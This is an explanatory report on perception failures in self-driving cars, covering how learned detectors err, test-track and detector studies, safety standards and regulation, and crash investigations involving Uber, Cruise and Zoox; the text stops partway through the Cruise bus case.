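# Perception failures in self-driving vehicles and the regulation of learned components through safety standards

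## How a self-driving car works and who sets its safety rules

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that can perform the whole task of driving, within stated conditions, without a human driver. The hardware and software that do the driving are called the automated driving system (ADS). Manufacturers build much of an ADS from neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour comes from training on recorded examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Parts built this way are called learned components. They recognise people, vehicles and signs far better than hand-written programs, but they can also make serious mistakes when every sensor works and the code runs as intended. The main safety standards for car electronics were developed around faults, and carmakers, safety engineers and regulators still disagree about how far such standards can govern behaviour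 learned from data.

### From the kerb to the brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb from behind a parked van, 25 metres ahead of a driverless taxi travelling at 30 miles an hour, or about 13.4 metres per second. If hard braking on a dry road slows the taxi by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 13 metres to stop. That leaves 12 metres, or nine-tenths of a second, to detect the pedestrian, decide to brake and apply the brakes. In an interview for Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the driverless-taxi company Waymo, said of an object appearing from behind a parked car, "Milliseconds really matter." Engineers usually divide a self-driving system's work into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, and the system repeats this cycle many times a second.

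In the sensing stage, the car measures its surroundings. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes roles for cameras, lidar and radar that are typical of cars carrying all three. Cameras pick up the wording of signs and the colour of traffic lights. Lidar bounces laser light off nearby surfaces to measure their three-dimensional shape. Radar does the same with radio waves, but also measures how fast things are moving and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. Tesla relies on cameras alone, a choice the industry has argued about for years. Many cars also store a detailed map, which gives the position of the kerb in advance but not the positions of pedestrians. Engineers write the code that runs the sensors and aligns their measurements in time and space, so little at this stage is learned.

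Perception turns those measurements into a list of objects, their positions and the free space between them. Machine learning took over this stage first and most completely. People, or increasingly other software, go through recordings and draw a named box, called a label, around each pedestrian, cyclist and car. The network contains millions of adjustable numbers. A training program feeds it an image, measures the error between its output and the label, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce that error. After many repetitions, the output comes close to the labels and, if training has gone well, close to the truth on images from outside the training set. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, so an engineer who wants the network to behave differently has no line of code to correct and must change the data or the training procedure and train again.

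For each candidate object, the network produces a position, a category and a confidence score. The score is usually a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the input more closely resembles what the network learned to associate with that category. Engineers choose a threshold, say 0.5, and the software lists only the objects that score above it. In the first camera frame, the van still hides most of the pedestrian, so she scores 0.35 and is left off the list. A few frames later she scores 0.8 and is added. If a real person never scores above the threshold, or does so too late to matter, that person is a missed object. If a shadow scores above it, or a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus, that is a false detection. Lowering the threshold gives fewer missed objects but more false detections, and raising it does the opposite. Both errors can be dangerous, since a car that brakes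 hard for a shadow may get hit from behind. A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80 per cent chance that the object is there only if someone has compared the scores with the outcomes and found that they agree.

To drive, the car also needs to estimate how the objects it has detected will move. Software matches detections from one frame to the next to estimate the pedestrian's speed and direction, then predicts where she might go over the next few seconds. She might continue across the road, stop at the edge of the van or jump back, and a typical prediction model assigns a probability to each path. Early systems used hand-written assumptions, such as that people keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction. Current systems mostly learn from recorded traffic, which supplies its own labels because it shows what each person did next.

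The information passed between the stages has also changed. According to Understanding AI, programmers of early systems decided which facts to keep about each object. For a vehicle, these might have been its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Waymo's present system learns its own numerical description of each object, which for a pedestrian may include the position of the head, arms and legs. Dolgov explained that nobody can list in advance all the variables that good driving depends on. The learned description can hold more of the relevant information, but engineers can no longer read it directly.

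Planning means choosing a path and a speed. In older designs, a program generates many candidate paths and scores each with hand-written penalties for collision risk, breaking traffic law and discomfort. In this case it would probably choose to brake in lane, unless the next lane was clear and the gap ahead was too short to stop in. Learned planners have been replacing these programs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that both predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates paths for the car. A separate layer on board verifies each path before the car follows it. Waymo describes this layer, which applies physical limits and traffic laws, as also based on AI.

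The control stage converts the chosen path into steering angles and brake pressure, and corrects for any difference between the car's intended and actual positions. Engineers still write most of this software by hand, using control theory that they can analyse mathematically. Some developers, including Tesla and Wayve, have moved towards an end-to-end network, a single trained model that turns sensor data into a path or a control command. The five stages still describe what such a system has to do, even if no separate piece of software corresponds to each.

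### Driver assistance, automated driving and the limits of use

Ordinary cars use much of the same technology for driver assistance, which steers or brakes while a human remains responsible for watching the road. The usual scale for describing these systems comes from SAE International, an engineering society, and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a report for the US Congress, gives the combination of lane centring and adaptive cruise control (which holds a set distance to the car in front) as an example of Level 2, where the driver supervises throughout. A Level 3 system drives by itself in certain places or traffic conditions, but a person must take over when it reaches its limits. At Level 4 no person needs to take over, so the car may have no steering wheel, although most Level 4 cars so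 far have kept theirs. A Level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere a human could, but none is on sale. SAE counts Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems. The driverless taxis that figure most in the safety debate are Level 4.

If driver assistance misses the pedestrian behind the van, the driver is supposed to see her and brake, but nobody on board a driverless taxi has that duty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 161,824 times that Waymo's remote staff helped a car in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4.9 for every 1,000 miles. Remote staff can help a car that has stopped in front of a puzzling obstruction, but their help can't replace a reaction within nine-tenths of a second.

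A Level 4 system is driverless only inside its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. The ODD includes the map boundary that passengers see in the app, as well as limits on road type. Hubbard recounts that Waymo halted freeway driving for more than two months in 2026 and gradually resumed it from the end of July, while its cars kept carrying passengers on other streets. In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the company had expanded its map boundaries in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area within a single week. Software can easily keep a car inside a map boundary, but limits on fog or heavy rain are harder to enforce because the car has to detect the bad weather with the sensors that the weather impairs.

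### Where driverless services operate

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi service. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that it carried passengers on 15 million rides in 2025 and by late October 2026 was operating in 15 US cities, with London and Tokyo among its planned markets. Its fleet had about 4,000 vehicles that month, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports a plan to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. The most reliable figures on use come from California, where companies must file data with the state's Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard found 1.53 million driverless rides in the September 2026 filings, or roughly 357,000 a week. MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026) put the weekly total for all cities above 500,000, which is plausible given the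 California figure but does not rest on a public filing.

In China, the technology company Baidu runs a service called Apollo Go. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language account of Baidu's third-quarter results, reports that the service had a footprint of 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the quarter. The city count is not directly comparable with Waymo's 15, because a footprint can include cities where the cars are still being tested. Baidu was running fully driverless commercial services in Shenzhen and Dubai but was still testing in London and Hong Kong. Over the same three months, Waymo's cars covered 33.3 million miles (54 million kilometres) in California alone, nearly half of them with no passenger aboard.

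### Standards and regulations

Safety expectations for these vehicles come from regulations, which are binding law, and standards, which companies normally follow by choice. Committees of experts, most of them from industry, write the standards. American usage blurs the distinction because the binding federal rules for new cars are called Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. From here on, "standard" on its own means the voluntary kind. A carmaker can still require a supplier to follow a voluntary standard by writing it into their contract, and a legislature can make one compulsory by citing it in a regulation.

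Of the five standards that matter most here, four come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, and one comes from the American safety organisation UL.

- ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics or software.
- ISO 21448 deals with harm that can arise although nothing has malfunctioned, for instance because a sensor or an algorithm performs too poorly for the situation.
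- ISO/PAS 8800 extends both of these to artificial intelligence in road vehicles.
- UL 4600 concerns the safety case for an autonomous product, a structured argument, with evidence, that it is acceptably safe.
- ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating an ADS as a whole.

ISO issues a "publicly available specification" (PAS) or a "technical specification" (TS) when a full international standard on a subject would be premature. Its catalogue already lists ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), as due for revision. Although the document is called "publicly available", it costs 227 Swiss francs, whereas anyone can read a regulation for free.

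Countries differ on whether a regulator must approve a car before it goes on sale. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets federal standards and no authority approves it first. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, writes those standards, investigates suspected defects once vehicles are on sale, and can require a recall, which is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. Europe and many other places use type approval. An authority or its appointed technical service examines documents and tests sample vehicles, and the manufacturer may sell that type of vehicle only after the authority approves it. An approval from one European Union country is valid in the others. Regulators that use type approval can therefore demand evidence about a learned component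 before the car is sold, while NHTSA mostly acts on evidence from cars already on the road.

American states fill part of the gap, because they control who may operate a vehicle on their roads. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) describes California's system, the most developed of them. A company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles, and to get it must state that it has tested the car and reasonably determined that it is safe. To run a commercial taxi service, it also needs a permit from the Public Utilities Commission. The Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend its own permit if the cars prove dangerous, as it did in October 2023 to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, after one of Cruise's driverless cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet.

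## How learned perception goes wrong

A perception error is a difference between the car's actual surroundings and the perception software's output. Small errors, such as placing a parked car ten centimetres too far to the left, are common and rarely matter. Others are large enough that the car should have driven differently. Engineers classify these larger errors by type, because missing a pedestrian and misplacing one usually have different causes and need different fixes. The table shows how each type might affect the pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

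| Kind of error | What the software reports | A common cause in a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Nothing, although she is in the road | Few training examples resembled her clothing, her posture or the light |
| Phantom object (a false detection) | A pedestrian where there is only a shadow | The shadow shares features with the pedestrians in the training data |
| Wrong class | A cyclist or a post, in the right place | Two categories look alike from this angle, or the object fits none of the categories |
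| Wrong position or speed | A pedestrian two metres further away than she is | The network infers distance, or parts hidden from view, from typical sizes and shapes |
| Flickering identity | A pedestrian who vanishes and comes back as a new one | The confidence score keeps crossing the threshold from frame to frame |
| Misplaced confidence | Any of these errors, with a score close to 1 | Training pushed scores towards the extremes |

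One kind of failure can lead to another. If the network misses her in two frames out of three, the tracking software has too few measurements to estimate her speed.

### Gaps in the data and misleading cues

Training reduces a network's average error over its examples, so a situation with few examples has little influence on the result. Suppose a training set holds 10,000 pedestrians in clear air and 40 in smoke. A network that misses all 40 can still have an error rate below half a per cent. Networks also produce outputs for situations that the examples never covered, even though training has not checked those outputs against correct answers.

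Large image collections have such gaps too. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) found that a public set of 100,000 driving images, about 27,500 of them taken at night, lacked night scenes with emergency lights switched on. They had to add artificial flashing lights to the pictures.

The situations a network handles in use can also differ from those in its training because the world changes or the fleet moves. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. Missy Cummings, an automation specialist and former safety adviser at NHTSA, gave an example in her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. In March of that year, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. By her account, the car had detected the bus, but a model misjudged where its rear was by using the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and the software rejected lidar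 measurements that showed the rear correctly. Cummings warned that a fleet moving to a city with different buses could have similar problems.

Even with plenty of examples, a network may depend on the wrong features. If nearly all the pedestrians in the training images stand upright near a crossing, an upright outline and painted stripes will both raise the network's pedestrian score, although nobody chose the stripes as evidence of a person. Testing on more images of the same sort won't expose the problem, because the stripes and people still appear together. The problem shows up when a person crosses where there are no stripes.

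In the laboratory, small changes to a road sign can make a network misread it. Such attacks have worked much less often on commercial cars than researchers expected, possibly because many of these cars store a sign's reading once they have recognised it.

### Reflective clothing on the test track

Reflective strips on the arms and legs help drivers notice pedestrians at night, because people quickly recognise the moving pattern as someone walking. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) tested whether the strips also help automatic emergency braking, a form of driver assistance that brakes when the driver fails to. Kidd and Spivey work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

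IIHS researchers drove three small 2023 SUVs at 25 miles per hour towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. The dummy wore black clothing, white clothing, a reflective jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips at the joints and limbs. The road was unlit, lit to 10 lux, or lit to the 20 lux that federal guidance recommends for crossings. The cars hit the dummy in 59 per cent of 167 trials, with rates of 88 per cent for the Mazda CX-5, 84 per cent for the Honda CR-V and 2 per cent for the Subaru Forester. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each outfit, shown below for the Honda and the Mazda with low beams.

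| Car and street lighting | Black clothing | White clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

Neither car slowed for the strips. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered separate bright segments instead of a whole human form, but they do not know. Each car made at most three runs per condition in each crossing direction, so chance may partly explain some of the other results, such as the Honda's weaker braking for white clothing in better light. The strip results are harder to attribute to chance because they were the same for both cars at all three light levels.

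The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in an earlier IIHS night test, which uses dummies dressed in black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage manufacturers to design detection narrowly around them, and recommend that testers vary the clothing.

Newer cars do better on average. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring organisation AAA, reports a similar test of a 2024 Honda Accord and 2025 versions of the Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. On an unlit track at 25 miles per hour, the cars avoided a dummy in ordinary clothing in 12 of 20 runs. In 2019, earlier versions of the same four models hit it every time.

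AAA then dressed the dummy in the fluorescent and reflective shirt and trousers that American road crews wear. The total number of successful runs rose slightly, to 13 of 20, but some cars improved while another got worse. The Malibu went from one successful run in five to three, the Tesla went from four to five, and the Camry stopped every time in both outfits. The Accord went from two to none and gave no warning, although by day it had stopped in all five runs for the same outfit. The effect of high-visibility clothing therefore depends on the detector, and a buyer cannot tell from the average whether a given car fails to detect people wearing it.

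Braking tests measure the whole system, so a collision does not prove a perception error. By day, with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the Tesla issued a warning in every run, so it had evidently detected something in its path, but it never applied its emergency brakes and hit the dummy twice. The Accord's lack of warnings at night more strongly suggests a perception error, though only recordings from inside the system could confirm this. Headlights and cameras also differ between cars. None of the seven vehicles in the two studies was a driverless taxi, and many driverless taxis carry lidar, which supplies its own light.

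### Flashing lights and flickering detections

Emergency lights can make a detector lose an object it recognised a moment earlier. Feldman and colleagues used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds. Flashing lights on the Civic's roof were off for the first half and on for the second. They ran four publicly available detectors on each frame. The scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off, but with the lights on, the scores from three of the detectors, including the fairly recent YOLOv9, repeatedly fell below 0.4. One detector, SSD, gave the car a score of 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

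The researchers traced the cause to the flashing lights by comparing two rates. In a recording of a car with blue lights, the scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and when the researchers measured the lamp with a light sensor in the laboratory, it flashed at the same rate. Glare from each flash changes the car's colours in the image, and the score changes with them. At a threshold of 0.5, a car with such scores could drop off the list of objects and return more than once a second. At 30 miles per hour, a vehicle covers about 10 metres between flashes.

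The effect was strongest in the dark and varied with the type of light. Under one set of blue lights, the detector Faster R-CNN still gave the car a confidence score above 0.9 in 90 per cent of frames, but under a red and blue set, a fifth of its scores were below 0.4.

Tracking software can keep an object on the list for a few frames after the last detection, which should in principle bridge short gaps. Feldman and colleagues added three common trackers to Faster R-CNN and found that none made up for the lost detections, though they tested this on only one recording. When a tracker drops an object and later picks it up again, it may assign a new identity and restart its estimate of the object's speed. Software that removes glare from photographs made the pictures look better but did not significantly improve detection, and it ran too slowly for driving.

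Sixteen crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles prompted the research, but the research does not explain them. The researchers had no access to Tesla's detector, and they acknowledge that investigators had identified driver distraction as a primary cause. The four detectors they tested were trained on a general collection of photographs, so a network trained on a carmaker's own road recordings might perform better. NHTSA told the researchers it knew of some driver assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights.

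### When the confidence score is wrong

A detector's confidence score can be misleading even if it stays steady. A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, but networks often score too high. The usual measure of error in training keeps falling as the score for a correct answer rises from 0.9 to 0.99, so training keeps pushing scores towards 0 and 1 long after the network has the answers right. On unfamiliar images, the scores may remain extreme while the answers get worse.

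To check calibration, engineers run the detector on new images, sort its detections into bands by score, and compare the average score in each band with the share that were correct. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in band b − average score in band b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in band b, N is the total, and Σ is the sum over all the bands. Zero is a perfect result, but it can hide poor calibration in some scenes. Suppose 1,000 detections score 0.9 and 900 are correct, which makes the gap zero. If 20 of them came from smoky scenes and only 8 of those were correct, the detector was right 40 per cent of the time in smoke and 91 per cent elsewhere. The formula also leaves out every pedestrian the detector missed.

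One common repair is to divide the network's raw output by a constant before converting it to a score. A raw output of 4 normally becomes a score of 0.98, but if engineers divide it by 2 first, the score is 0.88. They choose the constant that makes the scores best match how often detections are correct on data kept out of training. This makes the scores more accurate on average, but dividing every output by the same constant leaves their order unchanged, so a shadow that scored higher than a pedestrian will still score higher.

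Misplaced confidence affects prediction as well as perception. In May 2025, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the driving software in 270 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). Claims Journal (2025) reports that the problem arose above 40 miles per hour, when another vehicle edged out of a driveway at right angles to the road. Press coverage described the fault as a confident but inaccurate prediction. A robotaxi in that situation had braked hard but still hit the other car.

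### Learned and hand-written recognition compared

A hand-written program might classify something as a pedestrian if it is between 1 and 2.2 metres tall, less than 1 metre wide and moving slower than 4 metres per second. Anyone who reads the rule can see that it would miss a crawling toddler or an adult carrying a wide box. An engineer can trace the width limit to the requirement behind it, edit one line to raise the limit to 1.5 metres, and know that the change affects only objects between 1 and 1.5 metres wide.

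When a network misses people wearing reflective strips, engineers can't fix the error by changing a line of code, because the same weights shape the network's output for every image. They can add pictures of people wearing strips and train it again, which will probably raise the scores for strips but will also change other scores. If the old network misses 300 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set and the new one misses 200, the new network is better overall, but its 200 misses might include 60 people whom the old one found. Nobody can predict which 60, so developers have to rerun their tests after each round of training, and they will notice only the losses that their tests cover.

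Feldman and colleagues designed their own remedy for flashing lights. They trained a second copy of the detector on night images with added lights, ran it alongside the original so that none of the original's detections would be lost, and merged the results. In tests on real videos with two of the detectors, the average score for cars rose by 0.20 and the lowest scores by 0.33. Running both copies takes more computing, and the merged results include the original's phantom objects as well as its correct detections.

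Despite all this, developers had good reason to give up hand-written recognition, which performed far worse. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, a neural network had an error rate of about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the best entry that used human-designed features. People vary too much in shape, clothing and posture for anyone to write rules that cover them. A program that misses many more pedestrians is less safe, even if engineers can read all of it. Hand-written software can also be hard to correct, because thousands of readable rules can interact in ways that no single engineer foresees.

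Cummings describes self-driving car failures as human coding errors that have replaced human driving errors. She is right that people choose the training data, categories and thresholds, and are responsible for them. But in her own example of the bus, a model estimated a shape poorly, and an inspector looking for a mistyped line of code might never have found the error. Such errors show up in testing or on the road.

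### Phantom braking

Phantom braking is when a car brakes hard for no apparent reason. According to IEEE Spectrum, NHTSA wrote to Tesla in May 2022 about 758 such complaints concerning the Model 3 and Model Y, and a year later the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported 1,500 complaints about braking in Teslas. Other manufacturers' cars also braked this way. Cummings called the cause a mystery. Some experts had blamed the drivers behind for following too closely, which may explain a collision but not why the car in front braked.

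One possible cause is a phantom object, such as a shadow that the detector classifies as an obstacle. The software might also place a real lorry in the wrong lane, or wrongly predict that a car alongside is about to cut in. An outdated speed limit in the map could make the car slow abruptly without any perception error. Sometimes the car may have braked for a real hazard that the driver failed to notice. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the car's record of the objects it detected and the path it planned, but a complaint contains only what the driver saw. The 758 complaints show that many owners had the experience, but not how often it happened per mile or which cause was the most common. Tesla has also replaced the software several times since.

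Driverless cars have had the same problem. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA opened an investigation of Zoox in May 2024 after its vehicles braked unexpectedly and two motorcyclists were hurt in rear-end collisions with them. The agency closed the case in April 2025 after Zoox recalled the 258 vehicles involved for a software update. The update suggests that the cause lay in software, but it does not show whether the fault was in perception, prediction or planning. NHTSA said in a speech at its national forum on automated vehicles that cars still occasionally stop in their lane "for no apparent reason".

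Engineers can reduce phantom braking by raising the detection threshold, or by making the car wait until an object has appeared in several frames before it brakes hard. Both measures delay braking when the object is real. At 20 frames per second, waiting for three more frames takes 0.15 seconds. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 2 metres in that time, and the taxi approaching the parked van had 12 metres to spare.

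### Smoke at a fire scene

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at the scene of a fire, according to Zoox's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the fire in Las Vegas. The smoke hid the scene, and no cones closed it off. The car entered, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee, and the fire crew put cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox identified no injuries and said it had found no similar event.

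Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles running the software and reported that 100 per cent of them had the defect. A badly made brake part may affect only some of the cars that carry it, but every car in this fleet ran the same software and so had the same weakness. A software correction can also reach every car. Zoox's first filing, which NHTSA received on 8 July, describes a temporary measure to keep the cars away from active fires. On 15 July, 25 days after the event, the company sent updated software to all its vehicles in use on public roads. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reported the news two days later.

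Zoox left the recall form's field for the cause of the defect blank in both July's first filing and the amended one. It wrote that the update "enhances existing capability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke, so the earlier software must have had some ability to do so. The hard braking shows that the car reacted to something, though too late.

Smoke is difficult for a detector because it has no fixed outline and hides whatever is behind it from cameras and, if dense enough, from lidar. Software that treats all smoke as solid would brake for exhaust fumes and steam from manholes, while software that filters it out as clutter would let the car drive into it. A human driver slows down because they can't see ahead and because smoke suggests a fire. Traffic cones are probably much easier for a network because they vary little and appear often in road recordings. Without a stated cause, outsiders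 cannot tell whether Zoox's update would also handle thinner smoke or smoke at night, or whether it made the cars more likely to brake for steam.

In a press release of 8 July, the day of Zoox's first filing, NHTSA reported a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency services. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances, and some had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. In the accompanying letter to developers, NHTSA wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the inability to detect and respond to them a "functional insufficiency", a safety engineering term for a shortfall that can cause harm even when nothing has malfunctioned.

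## How a perception error becomes a dangerous movement

Many perception errors never lead to a dangerous movement. If the software mistakes a parked lorry for a parked van, for example, the car will still steer around it. A car can also move dangerously when its perception is correct. It may detect every child outside a school and still be going too fast to stop for one of them.

### Why most errors do no harm

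The planning software chooses a new path many times a second, so it can often correct for an error in one frame when the next frame arrives. The harm a lasting error can do depends partly on its direction. If the car perceives a stopped lorry as two metres too near, it brakes early, but if it perceives the lorry as two metres too far away, it brakes late. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) illustrates this asymmetry with an overestimated distance to a lorry. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that the usual accuracy scores for detectors do not account for the asymmetry, and proposes weighting each error by the effort the car would need to avoid a collision.

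The effect of a perception error on safety also depends on the car's speed and location. In the model used in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a perception failure with a probability of 1 in 1,000 reduced safety more on the open road than at a junction when the car was driving fast, but more at the junction when it was driving slowly.

The type of error also affects the risk of an accident. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) fed false perception results to a simulated car. Errors in recognising objects multiplied the odds of an accident by about four, more than timing errors did. A drift of 25 degrees to the right, one of the most dangerous conditions, multiplied the odds by seven.

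Even a brief perception error can cause a crash if the rest of the software handles it badly. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated one car following another on a highway and removed the car in front from the perception results for more than 0.4 seconds. The following car crashed in 27.3 per cent of runs. The crashes happened after the car in front had reappeared, because the braking software treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers 17 metres in that time. Software that kept a record of the car in front might have avoided many of these crashes with the same perception results.

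Investigators of real crashes have to follow the same chain, from the sensor data to the software's output and then the car's movement. The fault may be in a learned component, in hand-written code, or in the way one part uses another's output.

### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing, in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, obtained the system's record of the last seconds before the crash.

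According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, and the system reported no sensor failures during the trip. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
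| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Without them, it usually treated the object as stationary. Once a label had lasted a little longer, it assumed that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" was travelling along its lane. Both predictions placed the woman outside the car's path while she was walking towards it. The software also gave pedestrians an expected destination only near a crossing, but it could have predicted her path from her speed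 if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late to prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

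The delay probably mattered less than the changing labels. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle, and it could have stopped in a little over 40 metres within Uber's braking limits. When the delay began, the car was only about 22 metres away. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so braking without the delay would have lowered the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 miles per hour. Under the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been between 20 and 25 miles per hour.

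Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. That left the employee, who was looking at her phone, as the main safeguard. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) identifies her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a reason for several contributing factors.

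The NTSB did not identify which parts of the software were learned. The classifier was probably a neural network, but the rules that discarded the woman's tracking history and delayed braking were design decisions that engineers could state and change, and Uber changed both. It then replayed the sensor data through software from September 2018 and reported that the new version classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before impact. That version also contained other changes, so the replay does not show how much each change helped.

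### Cruise's left turn, June 2022

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco was turning left across oncoming traffic. Its software detected a car approaching at about 40 miles per hour, in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns, and predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), a safety feature called the reflexive planner then braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The oncoming car went straight and hit the Cruise car's rear right side. IEEE Spectrum reported that the crash injured passengers in both cars.

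The error was in the prediction, and nothing in the filing suggests an error about the other car's position or speed. Cummings, drawing on a report by the car safety expert Michael Woon, wrote that the oncoming car could not physically have turned at that speed. Arithmetic supports her. A car taking a bend with a 10-metre radius at 40 miles per hour would need a sideways acceleration of 32 metres per second squared, about three times what ordinary tyres can provide. The driver could have slowed down first, so the prediction was not absurd, but it was a weak reason to stop in the middle of a junction.

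Cruise emphasised that its cars had made more than 123,560 such turns with only one incident of this kind, and that the police considered the speeding driver most at fault. It called its recall voluntary, but Euronews (2022) reports that NHTSA disagreed, saying the law required Cruise to file. The agency said the software could incorrectly predict another vehicle's path or react too little when a road user suddenly changed direction.

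The prediction probably came from a learned model, since most developers were using learned prediction by then, but Cruise did not disclose whether it did. The link between prediction and braking was also at fault. An emergency stop is usually a safe response to uncertainty, but this one left the car in the path of oncoming traffic. Cruise later had to recall its software for a broader problem of unexpected hard braking, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on that problem warned of rear-end collisions.

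### Cruise and the articulated bus, March 2023

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco at about 10 miles per hour, damaging the car's front wing but injuring nobody. The bus had pulled out in front of the car from a stop and then slowed. Cruise and Cummings give different explanations of why the car braked too late.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed on 3 April, explains that the system at first perceived both sections of the bus. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one. The software inferred that the front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* adds that the software had recognised that the bus could bend. On this account, the perception software identified the vehicle correctly, but the car reacted to a prediction about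 the hidden front section instead of the actual movement of the rear section ahead of it.

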